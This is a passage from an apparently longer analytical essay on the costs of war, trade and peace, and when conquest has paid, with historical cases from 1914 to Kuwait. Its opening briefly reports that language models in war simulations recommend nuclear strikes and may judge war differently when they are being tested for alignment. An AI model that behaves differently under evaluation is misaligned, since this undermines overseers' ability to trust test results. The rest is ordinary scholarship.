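Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues' account of Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Models may also respond to the purpose of a test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. One explanation for the aggression in these simulations is that the models learned from a large body of writing about war and nuclear strategy, and a prompt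 about a crisis leads them to produce similar text.

Laboratory studies of people have other weaknesses. The participants are often students, the sums are small, and nobody risks dying or losing a home. Participants do at least lose real money when a deal fails, whereas a language model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed, unless its training has given it something like concern for the people in the story.

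### Very unequal players

These designs are least informative about a party that is almost certain to win. In the earlier example of a side that wins 999 times in 1,000 at almost no cost, the weaker side could keep at most 0.002 of the prize, or 4 cents if two people were bargaining over 20 dollars. Someone who turns down 4 cents loses almost nothing and may enjoy refusing. A population that turns down a tiny share of its land could lose everything else it has, so it faces a different decision.

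The stronger player in a laboratory also has only the power that the experimenter assigns. That player can't break a binding agreement, change the rules or stop the other player from going home with the participation fee. A very powerful state may be able to do the equivalent of all three. So when a participant with good odds honours a settlement, the result depends partly on the experimenter, who is stronger than both players.

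In the simulations, Payne's two states each led in one kind of weapon, and Chupilkin's players had identical options. Neither game set a highly capable player against a much less capable one. Researchers could partly fill this gap by varying one side's odds of winning from even to nearly certain, making war destroy part of the prize, letting the players agree on binding or non-binding payments, and measuring how much the weaker side keeps. They still could not test how the stronger side behaves once nobody can enforce the rules of the game on it.

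## Statistics on lost output and lost trade, and whether trade prevents war

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measures the economic losses from war by matching the national accounts of 60 countries with records of wars that began between 1870 and 2023. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting takes place falls almost 10 per cent below its earlier trend, and consumer prices rise about 20 per cent above theirs.

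The economist Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, calls the cost of war a sufficient statistic in rationalist models, meaning a single number that summarizes the information such a model requires. But in the bargaining model, the attacker's cost, rather than the total, protects a weak country, and the two sides' costs are very different.

### The cost of being the battlefield

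Federle and colleagues call a country a war site if military action took place on its soil. To find the sites of wars between states, they located 1,737 battles and added up the dead, wounded, missing and captured in each. They measure a war's intensity in a country as the casualties there divided by the country's prewar population. In the Gulf War, the sites were Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Israel, while the United States and ten other coalition members fought only abroad.

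Their method, known as local projections, works as follows:

1. Take a country's output in the year before a war starts.
2. Compare it with output in the year the war starts and in each of the next eight years.
3. Allow for the country's usual growth rate and its recent ups and downs.
4. Estimate how much of the remaining change goes with the intensity of a war at home, a war the country fights abroad, or a war between others.

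The main results are for a war whose casualties equal 2 per cent of the local population. Output reaches its lowest point after about four years, is still about 5 per cent below trend after eight, and takes about twelve to recover fully. If output fell and recovered in straight lines between those points, the total loss would be about 60 per cent of one year's output. Half of the wars lasted no more than two years, so most of this loss comes after the fighting stops.

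A shortage of machines and buildings seems to be one reason for the slow recovery. Eight years after the war began, the capital stock is still more than 4 per cent below trend. Monteiro notes that productivity recovers within about five years but capital stays low, even though new investment should then be unusually profitable. He suggests that lenders may have less collateral, and that a weaker currency makes foreign loans and imported machinery expensive.

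Monteiro also finds that lost capital can't explain the whole gap in output. If output and capital are both 5 per cent down and productivity is back to normal, the amount of labour must be about 5 per cent down too. Yet the population is only 0.1 per cent smaller. He thinks some people have stopped working, some skilled workers have left, and other people have missed years of education.

The average war is much worse than the typical one, because a few catastrophes pull the average up. Federle and colleagues count 694 cases in which a war began on a country's soil, and in half of them casualties were below 0.15 per cent of the population. Their main estimates assume that lost output rises in proportion to casualties, and a more flexible version departed only moderately from proportionality. On this assumption, a war with median casualties would reduce output by less than 1 per cent even in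 its worst year. Many wars have therefore probably cost even the battlefield country much less than the headline figure.

Two earlier drafts reported larger losses, but the three versions describe different wars. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024) put the fall in output at about 30 per cent in the June 2024 draft, and Federle and colleagues lowered it to 20 per cent in the September draft.

| Version | Wars included | What the estimate describes | Fall in output |
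|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Wars between states with more than 10,000 casualties | The average large war | About 30% |
| September 2024 | All wars between states | The average war between states | 20% |
| March 2026 | Wars between states, civil wars and colonial wars | A war with casualties of 2% of the population | Nearly 10% |

The change in definition probably explains most of the difference. Casualties averaged 3.5 per cent of the population in wars between states, against 0.74 per cent in the others. If 2 per cent casualties reduce output by 10 per cent, 3.5 per cent would reduce it by about 17 per cent, close to the September figure. The published estimates also barely change when Federle and colleagues leave out the civil and colonial wars and keep the intensity at 2 per cent. So the lower figure mainly describes a milder war, and doesn't mean a war of a given size does less damage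 than the drafts suggested.

### Fighting on someone else's land

On average, output did not fall relative to trend in countries that fought only abroad. Federle and colleagues think military spending offset the other effects of war, and they mention that economists have explained American and British economic growth during both world wars this way. In the September draft, output could even rise if the fighting was far enough away.

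Output is a poor measure of what war costs these countries, because making shells adds to it just as making shirts does. Their military spending rises by about 1 per cent of output at first and by 2.5 per cent in the fourth year. If it rises steadily in between, the extra spending over those five years adds up to about 9 per cent of one year's output. With total output unchanged, they have to consume less, invest less or borrow from abroad. Blomberg and Hess found in 2012 that consumption drops sharply even in small wars, whether or not the country started them.

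A country where the war is fought loses much more than one that fights abroad. Its military spending rises by about as much, and on the straight-line estimate it also loses 60 per cent of a year's output. Its courts become less independent and its elections less fair, and Federle and colleagues don't find these changes in countries that fight abroad.

Winning a war protects a country's economy less than fighting it abroad does. When wars between states were fought on a country's own soil, winners lost less output than losers, but their output still fell and their prices also rose. Winners were also more likely than losers to have fought abroad. Among countries with usable output figures, 117 winners and 30 losers fought abroad, while 27 winners and 27 losers had fighting on their own soil. Large coalitions probably inflate the number of winners abroad, since each member is counted separately.

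Countries that start wars are much less likely to have them fought on their own land. A strong state can often choose where to fight. Konrad and Morath (2025) emphasise in their theory of alliances that war does the most collateral damage in front-line states. A powerful country that gains an ally nearer its rival may shift the expected battlefield from its own land to that ally's.

In the bargaining model, destruction abroad deters an attacker only if it damages what the attacker wants. In the earlier example of a side that wins nine times in ten, the weaker side could keep at most 0.15 of the prize if war would leave it undamaged, and 0.42 if war would destroy 30 per cent of it. The 0.42 limit applies to an attacker that wants the weaker side's factories. If the attacker wants a sea passage or a different government, bombing the factories doesn't reduce the prize, and the limit is still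 0.15. An attacker that wants to cripple a rival may even count the damage as a gain.

The output figures can't show whether conquest is profitable. Federle and colleagues use present-day borders for every year, so they count a province that a country conquered and still holds as part of that country even before the conquest. Acquiring the province therefore adds nothing to the country's measured output. The figures measure how war affected production on a given piece of land, but not any gain from acquiring it.

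Federle and colleagues report that a country fighting abroad suffers more damage if it traded more with the war site. Their clearest figures are for countries that take no part in the war. If such a country's imports from the war site were worth 3 per cent of its output, its output falls by about 2 per cent. A country with no such imports and no common border with the war site is largely unaffected.

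German imports from France were worth about 2 per cent of German output in 2023, while Canadian imports from the United States were worth about 15 per cent of Canadian output. A war in the United States would therefore hurt Canada badly even if no fighting reached Canadian territory.

*The Economic Impact of Russia's Invasion of Ukraine on European Countries* (2026) estimates that the war in Ukraine slowed economic activity and significantly raised inflation in Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy.

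Monteiro warns that some of the effects attributed to trade may be due to distance. Countries trade more with their neighbours, and war also sends refugees to neighbours and disrupts them in other ways. Federle and colleagues control for a common border, but countries can be close without sharing one. Monteiro recommends controlling for distance over the whole period after a war starts, to compare countries that are equally far away but traded different amounts.

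### How much trade war destroys

To measure lost trade, researchers have to estimate how much two countries would have traded in peace. Glick and Taylor (2010), in *Collateral Damage*, use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from facts such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They treat the gap between predicted and actual trade as the effect of war. Their data go back to 1870, and they estimate the effects both during a war and in the years after it.

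Glick and Taylor find that war does large and lasting damage to trade and national income. Their analysis also includes losses to neutral countries, which the two sides in a war have no reason to count when they decide to fight.

A country can lose more trade during the recovery from a war than during the war itself. Suppose trade with a neighbour is worth 1 unit a year and stops completely during a two-year war. If it then recovers in equal yearly steps over eight years, the country loses 2 units during the war and another 3.5 afterwards. An attacker who expects trade to recover fully as soon as the war ends would underestimate the loss by almost two thirds.

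Distrust is one cause of the delay. Korovkin and Makarin found that after the conflict with Russia began in 2014, even Ukrainian firms outside the combat areas traded less with Russia, and the decline was deeper in districts with fewer ethnic Russians. They attribute this to a loss of trust between Ukrainians and Russians, so repairing roads and ports would not bring that trade back.

Blomberg and Hess calculated in 2006 that terrorism, internal conflict and external conflict together can reduce a country's trade as much as a 30 per cent tariff would.

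Trade losses again fall mainly on the country where the war is fought. Federle and colleagues find that its exports and imports each eventually shrink by about 3 per cent of its pre-war output. In countries that fight only abroad, imports hardly change and exports rise slightly, although the rise disappears when the two world wars are excluded. A country fighting abroad may lose nearly all its trade with the enemy while its total trade stays about the same, because it buys and sells elsewhere or supplies its allies. The prospect of losing trade does little to deter an attacker that can easily replace it.

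### Whether trade prevents war

The liberal argument is that states that profit from trading with each other have more to lose by fighting. In a 1997 study of pairs of states between 1950 and 1985, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs with more trade relative to their output had fewer military disputes. They calculated the pair's trade as a share of each country's output and used the lower share, because the country that depends less on the trade is freer to start a fight.

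Katherine Barbieri had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. She studied the period from 1870 to 1938 and found that close economic ties made military disputes more likely. One possible reason is that neighbours and rivals that do a lot of business together have more to quarrel about. A country that depends heavily on another may also fear that the other will exploit this.

The two sides used different periods and different measures of dependence. Barbieri started from a partner's share of a country's total trade instead of trade with that partner as a share of the country's output. Suppose one country's foreign trade equals 4 per cent of its output and half of that trade is with a neighbour, while a second country's trade equals 80 per cent of its output and a tenth of it is with the same neighbour. The neighbour has a larger share of the first country's trade, but trade with it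 equals 2 per cent of the first country's output and 8 per cent of the second's.

| | Trade with the neighbour as a share of all trade | Trade with the neighbour as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| First country | 50% | 2% |
| Second country | 10% | 8% |

The first country is much more dependent by Barbieri's kind of measure, but the second is by Oneal and Russett's, which uses trade as a share of output. The share of output suits the bargaining argument better because it measures how much of its income a country puts at risk. But neither measure shows how easily the country could replace the lost trade.

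Because states may be able to replace trade lost in a war by trading with others, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig expect trade between two states to discourage war between them, and trade with other states to weaken that effect. In their 2008 article, data on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 fit both predictions. A worldwide fall in tariffs could therefore make some pairs of states safer and others less safe, depending on whether their trade with each other grew enough to outweigh the effect of new opportunities to trade elsewhere.

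Federle and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A country's total trade relative to its output helps predict whether a war between states will begin on its soil, but doesn't help predict civil or colonial wars. They test one country at a time, so they can't separate trade with a likely enemy from other trade.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care less about present trade than about the trade they expect. In his theory, a state that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace while it expects trade to continue. If it expects its partner to cut it off, its dependence gives it a reason to seize what it needs while it still can. Japan in 1941 fits this account. American sanctions had restricted its oil supply, and Federle and colleagues cite the argument that this convinced Japan's leaders that they had to secure oil in South-East Asia quickly.

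The earlier example of shifting power shows how much trade's power to prevent war depends on whether both sides expect trade to last. The declining side attacked unless its own cost of war plus nine tenths of the rising side's cost was at least 3.4 times the prize's yearly yield. Suppose that trade is worth a tenth of that yield to each side every year, and that a war would stop it for ten years. At the same discount factor of 0.9, the lost trade is worth 0.65 of a year's yield to each side today. With the rising side's loss weighted by nine tenths, the two losses add up to about 1.2 of the required 3.4. If both sides expect trade to end next year anyway, war would cost only the declining side's trade for this year, which adds just 0.1.

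Even secure and profitable trade would cover only about a third of the necessary cost in this example. Leaders may also want things that they don't weigh against trade. Federle and colleagues reviewed historical accounts of wars between states and found nationalism among the causes of 57 wars, long-term economic aims among those of 35, and revenge among those of 18. Many wars had several causes. A government might accept a trade agreement instead of war if it wants markets or raw materials, but probably not if it wants to unite a nation or avenge a defeat.

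### The war between trading partners in 1914

The First World War is the standard objection to the liberal argument that trade prevents war. According to John Maynard Keynes, Britain sold more to Germany before the war than to any country except India, and bought more from it than from any country except the United States. Germany was also Russia's largest customer and supplier. All three countries had a great deal to lose, yet Germany fought both Britain and Russia, and its war with Britain lasted more than four years.

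Norman Angell had argued that conquest no longer paid, and the cost of the First World War arguably proved him right. But high costs did not prevent the war. It is therefore strong evidence against the view that trade makes war between major partners impossible, but much weaker evidence against the view that trade makes war less likely.

Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that the First World War was not a failure of economic interdependence. The crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were less closely tied to the world economy than the Western powers were, and alliances then drew the others in. Austria-Hungary had closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906, and Serbia had found other buyers, so by 1914 Serbia had much less trade with Austria-Hungary to lose.

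This explains where the crisis started better than it explains why Germany was willing to fight Russia, a large trading partner, and to risk war with Britain. Copeland argues that German leaders were willing because they feared that Russia would outgrow Germany and that the other empires would deny it access to their markets and raw materials. On this view, Germany's trade at the time was a poor guide to what its leaders thought they would give up by going to war.

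German leaders could also have feared decline without expecting trade to collapse. Federle and colleagues cite the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that Germany's elites were deeply worried about losing the arms race with Britain, France and Russia, because the country's federal constitution limited how much money the central government could raise. Germany's leaders expected their military position to get worse even though the trade figures were excellent, which is a motive for preventive war of the kind Powell describes.

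Germany also hoped to replace some of the trade it would lose. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of its general staff, changed the plan of attack so that the army would not cross the Netherlands. He wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral so that Germany could keep importing supplies through it, and he called it Germany's windpipe. Britain's blockade later made this route much less useful than he had hoped, but his plan fits Martin and colleagues' argument about alternative sources of trade.

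Germany planned to fight its western war in Belgium and France, and much of the worst damage fell on places whose people had little say in starting the war. In Federle and colleagues' data, the most severe war by casualties relative to population took place in what is now Slovenia, where Italy and Austria-Hungary fought a long series of battles.

Trade may also have helped prevent an earlier war. The great powers were already major trading partners when they came through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and over the Balkans in 1912 and 1913 without a general war. Even if trade halved the risk in each crisis, war could still have come eventually, and historians would find it hard to establish why the earlier crises had not led to one.

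### Cause, effect and the wars that didn't happen

A link between trade and peace doesn't prove that trade causes peace. States that expect to go to war with each other trade less, because their firms look for safer partners and their governments avoid depending on an enemy. Suppose 100 friendly pairs of states trade heavily and one of them goes to war, while 100 hostile pairs trade little and ten of them do. War is then ten times as common among the pairs that trade little, even if trade has no effect.

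Other biases work in the opposite direction. Neighbours trade more and fight more, so trade can appear to cause wars that are really due to proximity. Governments may also sign trade agreements with a likely enemy to make peace more secure, as Martin, Mayer and Thoenig argued in 2012. Researchers who ignored this motive would find trade agreements between old enemies and might wrongly conclude that the agreements did no good.

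Researchers have tried to estimate the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade together. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny found in 2004 that conflict reduces trade but that trade doesn't reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that trade does promote peace once the estimates properly account for the size of the countries and the distance between them. Since the result depends on such modelling choices, the statistics support a modest effect of trade on peace better than a strong one.

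The output estimates raise a similar question, because a weak economy might cause a war rather than result from it. Federle and colleagues find that growth tends to slow and inflation to rise before civil and colonial wars, so some of the later decline might have happened without the war. They find no such pattern before wars between states. Their estimates for wars between states also barely change when they exclude six wars in which short-term economic trouble seems to have played an important part, including the Falklands War of 1982.

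Expected growth is harder to rule out as a source of bias than past growth. If an attacker targets a country because that country is about to become richer and stronger, the target would have grown faster than its trend in peace, so the estimates understate its losses. If a country attacks because its own prospects are poor, some of its later losses would have happened anyway, so the figures for countries that fight abroad may exaggerate their losses from the war.

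Another kind of selection affects every average in this literature, because only wars that took place leave data. Suppose that ten disputes would cost an attacker 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 if they led to war, and that victory is worth slightly less than 4 in each. The attacker fights only the three wars that cost less than victory is worth. Those three cost 2 on average, while all ten would have averaged 5.5.

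Attackers also choose wars that they expect to keep away from home. The finding that countries fighting abroad stay on trend therefore mostly describes states that had this choice. A state whose enemy could hit back at its cities, as a nuclear power can, might do much worse. A large war between two nuclear powers would probably cost both sides more than any war in the records since 1870, which include no such war.

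## Historical cases: when conquest paid

Output figures leave out what a conqueror takes, so to find out whether conquest pays, one has to count what the victor got from particular conquests. Before the First World War, Norman Angell argued that a conqueror of a modern economy would get nothing.

### Angell's argument

Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, reasoned as follows:

1. Much of the wealth of a modern country consists of claims such as bank deposits, bonds and shares, which are valuable only while people trust that someone will honour them.
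2. A conqueror who confiscates these claims destroys that trust, so they lose their value in his hands.
3. Banks and merchants in different countries owe each other money, so the collapse spreads to the conqueror's own country.
4. To avoid this, he has to leave property with its owners, and then he has gained nothing by conquering them.

Angell imagined a German army looting the Bank of England. The other English banks relied on the Bank, so all of them would stop paying. Foreigners holding bills payable in London would find them worthless, and German merchants, who used a lot of London credit, would be among the losers. He expected German trade to lose many times the value of the stolen gold.

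Norman Angell argued that annexation would bring no profit. When a newspaper critic valued Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany took from France in 1871, at $330 million, Angell replied that its inhabitants still owned it. They paid the imperial treasury a little over $5 million a year, at the same rate per head as the Prussians who had conquered them.

Angell also pointed to bond prices. A Belgian government bond that paid 3 a year sold for 96, and a German one sold for 82. Investors therefore accepted a return of 3.1 per cent from Belgium but wanted 3.7 per cent from Germany, which had an army of two million men. He concluded that investors did not believe an invader could take a small country's wealth. The prices are limited evidence for this, because they also depend on how much each government has borrowed.

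Angell wrote that war was possible but futile, even for the winner, and that governments would go on preparing for it until public opinion changed. Many people wrongly remember him as having called war impossible shortly before 1914. People were already making this mistake before the war. *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (Angell, 1912) opens with a passage mocking people who had supposedly declared the danger of war an illusion.

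Angell also limited his claim to rich countries with settled populations. Jones (1915) explained in *The Economics of War and Conquest* that Angell had in mind economies with large companies, developed credit and a heavy dependence on foreign goods. Angell accepted that the Romans had profited from slaves, the Normans from English land and European settlers from new homes overseas. He argued that conquest caused losses in modern economies, but expected peace only if leaders came to believe this.

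Angell's argument is weakest on taxation. He wrote that modern governments spend what they raise in a territory on that territory. Germany taxed the Alsatians like other Germans, but nothing about credit forced it to. A conqueror could let all owners keep their property and still tax them heavily for its own benefit.

### What Germany took from France

Germany did something similar a generation later. It attacked France in May 1940, and the French government signed an armistice six weeks later. According to White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, Germany demanded payments of 400 million francs a day, or about 146 billion a year, which was more than a third of French output. The French central bank created the money and credited it to a German account. German officials used it to buy weapons and other goods from French firms, which received francs as they would from any customer.

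Between 1940 and 1944, the French government covered 30 per cent of its payments to Germany by taxation and 36 per cent by borrowing. It covered the remaining 34 per cent by creating money, which pushed up prices. Germany also set an exchange rate that overvalued its own currency by at least half, which made French goods cheap for German buyers.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
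| Payments to Germany (billion francs) | 81.6 | 144.3 | 156.7 | 273.6 | 206.3 |
| French output (billion francs) | 419 | 392 | 424 | 493 | 739 |
| Payments as a share of output | 19.5% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 55.5% | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the payments add up to 111 per cent of what France produced in 1939, or 147 per cent including the goods that German forces looted in 1940. The victors of 1815 demanded about a fifth of a year's output from France, and Germany demanded a quarter in 1871. The shares in the table may be somewhat too high because official output figures leave out the black market. If that market added a fifth to output, the share for 1943 would be 46 per cent instead of 55.5.

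Part of the money Germany took from occupied countries paid for the occupation, so that part was hardly profit. But Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, cite research showing that a considerable share went to the war against the Soviet Union. They also report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's total war costs.

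These figures contradict Angell's claim that a conqueror could not take a modern country's wealth. Germany let most French owners, though not Jewish ones, keep their property and took the output anyway. It didn't need to worry about French credit collapsing, because the war had already cut both countries off from much of the world's finance. Angell's argument applies only to a conqueror that still depends on foreign lenders.

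The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that economic historians think the French payments were probably close to the most a conqueror can extract while leaving the state intact. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that the payments required France to cut consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years, and that labour drafts and price controls added substantially to the burden.

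### Why the occupied population kept working

Most scholars after the war thought that nationalism had made such profits impossible. They expected an occupied people to strike, sabotage machines and shoot at soldiers until the occupation cost more than it brought in. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued instead that the amount of resistance depends on how ruthless the occupier is, and that an occupier willing to use enough force can make conquest pay.

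Liberman thought modern societies were especially easy to exploit. They produce more than their people need to survive, so there is more to take. Because few of their people grow their own food, an occupier can tell them to work or starve. Modern communications and records help the police find those who resist.

People under occupation also face a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be better off if everyone refused to work for the occupier. But a worker who refuses alone may lose her rations or her life without noticeably shortening the occupation, and if the others refuse, she benefits even if she keeps working. An occupier that can punish the first few people who resist therefore doesn't have to defeat the whole population at once.

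France fits this account, but other explanations fit it too. White writes that Germany needed few troops there because Marshal Pétain's government cooperated, and that it did so partly because its leaders expected Germany to win the war. If that expectation was the main reason they cooperated, Germany's success in battle let it take French output with few troops, and ruthlessness mattered less. Payments were highest in 1943, however, after the German defeat at Stalingrad had made a German victory less likely and German troops had occupied the rest of the country. By then, coercion probably mattered more than it had in 1940.

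Liberman also studied the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945 and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He found that conquest paid in most of these cases, and considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered industrial country was worth half as much as a committed ally. He acknowledged that the occupation of Belgium and the first months in the Ruhr brought no significant profit, which he blamed on a lack of ruthlessness. This explanation may be right, but it would be circular unless one can measure ruthlessness independently of how much the occupier extracted.

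Liberman's accounts leave out the cost of winning the war and other states' responses. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) points out that Liberman himself accepts that conquest typically doesn't pay once these are included. Liberman therefore showed that holding a modern country can yield at least as much as it costs, but he did not refute the loss claim by showing that the attacker ends up better off than before the war.

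### What an occupier can no longer seize

Brooks has two objections to Liberman's evidence. The first is that the countries it covers may have been unusually easy to exploit. A country counted as a case only if it lost a war and then came under enough control for the victor to try to extract something. A population that won't fight an invader hard may also put up little resistance to an occupier. France fell quickly in 1940 and then paid. Britain held out, and Brooks suspects that the British would have been much harder to exploit if Germany had conquered them.

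Brooks's second objection is that Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, supports him poorly. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany right after the war, but later it subsidised its allies. A 1988 report put the subsidy at 17 billion dollars a year. One estimate that Brooks cites puts the cost of the whole empire at up to 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, with Eastern Europe accounting for 64 per cent of that, or about 1.9 per cent of output. Liberman replied that the East European countries spent more on their armies than they received in subsidies. This offsets the subsidy only if those armies would have fought for the Soviet Union, which Brooks doubts.

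He then argues that changes in production have reduced what an occupier can get from the most advanced economies, even if nobody resists:

- Firms now spread production over many countries. An invader that captures a factory making gearboxes still needs engines and bodies from elsewhere, and foreign customers will look for a safer supplier.
- New products depend on investors who accept risk. A conqueror can't credibly promise not to confiscate the returns, so the investment dries up. This is another commitment problem, and here it hurts the stronger side.
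- A guard can see whether a labourer is digging, but not whether an engineer is thinking about the right problem. Close supervision may also discourage new ideas.
- Skilled people and money can leave. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, it found that the banks had already transferred their deposits abroad electronically.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, and an occupier can take 40 per cent of whatever it still produces but must spend 5 on guards. If most work is routine, output might fall to 80, and the occupier keeps 27. If output depends on foreign suppliers and inventive workers, it might fall to 30, and the occupier keeps 7. Before counting the cost of the war, a state that had been earning 10 a year from peaceful trade with this country would gain 17 a year from the first occupation and lose 3 a year from the second.

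Some earlier versions of this argument suggested that an occupier would have to ban computers and foreign news to keep control, which would ruin a modern economy. Liberman had already replied that cameras, microphones and databases help the police at least as much as computers help rebels. That is a strong reply about resistance, but it doesn't address missing suppliers or investors.

Brooks's arguments are mostly deductions, since no one had conquered the kind of economy he describes and tried to run it. He claims only that they are strong in combination, and only for the most advanced countries. They also don't apply when an attacker wants a country's oil or harbours. In *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of Liberman's book, the historian Danchev asks whether conquest pays in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Liberman's theory doesn't predict that it would, because it covers only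 industrial societies that an occupier can exploit.

### Taking the land without the people

The argument so far assumes that the conqueror wants the inhabitants to keep working. In North America, European fur traders needed Native Americans to trap the animals and sell them the skins. A settler who wanted to farm the land himself didn't need its owners' labor and gained more if they left.

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why whites sometimes bought this land and sometimes fought for it. They adapted a theory of legal disputes, according to a later summary, TOTM's *Raid or Trade?*. Settlers and tribes with claims to the same land could compare a treaty with a fight, as the parties to a lawsuit compare a settlement with a trial.

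Whether the settlers buy land or fight for it depends on who pays for the fighting. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to them, they would win a war nine times in ten, and the war would cost their side 60. If they have to pay for the war themselves, it is worth 30 to them, so they would rather buy the land at any price up to 70. If taxpayers elsewhere fund an army that bears 50 of the 60, war is worth 80 to the settlers, and they will pay no more than 20 for the land. The war still costs 60, but most of that now falls on people who won't get the land. Jackson and Morelli describe the same bias in leaders.

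Cheaper force alone should lower the price of land without causing a war, because a tribe that expects to lose will sell for less. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) found evidence of the lower price and concluded that the United States used its superior military strength to pay less for Indian land.

The model can explain why fighting replaced buying only if something makes a treaty costly or unacceptable. Suppose reaching an agreement with many scattered bands costs the settlers 25. If they would pay up to 70 in total, up to 45 is left for the tribe. If they would pay only 20, they won't negotiate. A tribe might also refuse the lower price because it could not live on the land it had left, or because it expected more settlers to arrive and demand the rest.

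Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but in the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, according to John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's findings, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Tierney notes that the United States set up a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s, and that before then settlers usually had to fight for themselves or rely on local militias.

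The timing supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The number of settlers was growing, gold drew many of them west, and on the Plains they met peoples who fought on horseback. Any of these changes could have led to more battles, even if the same people had kept paying for them. Congress also stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, so the number of treaties after that date doesn't show whether either side was willing to bargain.

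The count also makes the earlier decades look more peaceful than they were. In 1838, American soldiers forced most of the Cherokee out of the Southeast under a treaty that the Cherokee government had rejected, and thousands died. Such a treaty counts as trade in the data, even though it was imposed by force and left the Cherokee with a lasting loss of power. Force was already easy enough to use that it had begun to replace consent while treaties still outnumbered battles.

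Settlers and Native Americans didn't always fight over land. The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, lived unusually peacefully with their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century, until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755. Much of the Acadians' farmland was marsh they had reclaimed from the sea, so they had less reason than other settlers to take land the Mi'kmaq were using.

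### Java, where the Dutch kept the farmers

In Java, the Dutch wanted crops that only the inhabitants could supply in large quantities. After a costly war against Javanese rebels ended in 1830, the colonial government made villages grow coffee, sugar and indigo for export and paid the villagers low fixed prices. Javanese nobles and village heads supervised the work and received part of the proceeds. The Dutch government sold the crops in Europe, and in the 1850s the profits supplied roughly a third of its revenue.

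The Dutch system in Java resembled the occupation of France in leaving local authorities in place and making them collect for the conqueror. It also suited forced labour, because an official could count coffee trees and weigh sugar without trusting the people who produced them. Unlike American settlers with the Cherokee, the Dutch had a financial reason to keep the Javanese alive and on their land, though not to keep them well fed. Forced crops took land and labour from rice and contributed to famines in parts of Java in the 1840s.

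### Conditions under which conquest has paid

In these cases, conquerors profited most when they met little resistance, what they seized survived the fighting, they did not need the inhabitants to work willingly, and no outside power punished them. The table shows how far each case met these conditions.

| | Resistance after conquest | Prize after the fighting | Need for willing work | Outside punishment | Did conquest pay? |
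|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940–44 | Weak at first | Largely intact | Low | Defeat by the Allies | As an occupation, but Germany lost the war |
| Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union | Weak, with a few revolts | Badly damaged | Grew over time | Rivalry with the West | At first, then probably not |
| Native American land, 19th century | Often strong, but local | Land intact | None | Almost none | Yes, for the settlers |
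| Java after 1830 | Weak | Land and farmers in place | Low | None | Yes, for the Dutch treasury |
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Limited | Oil intact at first, deposits gone | Low for oil | Expulsion by a coalition | No |

Whether outside powers punished the conqueror seems to have mattered most. Germany met the other three conditions in France about as well as any conqueror of an industrial country has, but it spent the proceeds on a war that destroyed its own government. Iraq held oil-rich Kuwait for seven months and then lost it. The settlers and the Dutch could keep profiting for decades because no rival was willing to fight for the people they had conquered.

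Strong resistance did not save Native Americans, because removing the inhabitants did not reduce the value of the land to settlers. But an occupier that kills or expels skilled workers loses what they would have produced. So whether the conqueror needs the inhabitants' work also matters in the comparison with AI.

In the bargaining model, the winner could use whatever survived the war. If A can use only a fraction u of it, war is worth p(1 − d)u − c_A to A. In the earlier example, one side wins nine times in ten (p = 0.9), at a cost of 0.05 (c_A), in a war that destroys 30 per cent of the prize (d = 0.3). If u is 1, as it may be for farmland, war is worth 0.58 to that side. If u is 0.4, close to the share of French output that Germany took in a typical year, war is worth about 0.20. If u is 0.07, as for the advanced economy discussed earlier, the attacker loses slightly, even before counting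 trade.

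## Wars of strong states against weaker ones: outcomes and costs

In most of the calculations so far, the stronger side would win a war nine times in ten. Strong states have won less often in practice. The political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side was far more powerful than the other. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of the 200 such wars covered in his 2005 book of the same name.

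### How often the stronger side wins

Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a side's population by the number of its soldiers. He halves the result for the stronger side because a great power has commitments elsewhere. He includes a war if that side is still at least five times as powerful. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and about 2.5 million soldiers, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers. Even with its result halved, the United States was about 50 times as powerful.

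He attributes strong states' defeats to strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets its will to fight, as when guerrillas raid and withdraw or a strong state attacks civilians. When both sides used the same approach, nothing offset the difference in strength, and the stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker side could avoid the battles it would lose, and it won 63 per cent. Wars with opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others, which gave the stronger side's public time to tire of them.

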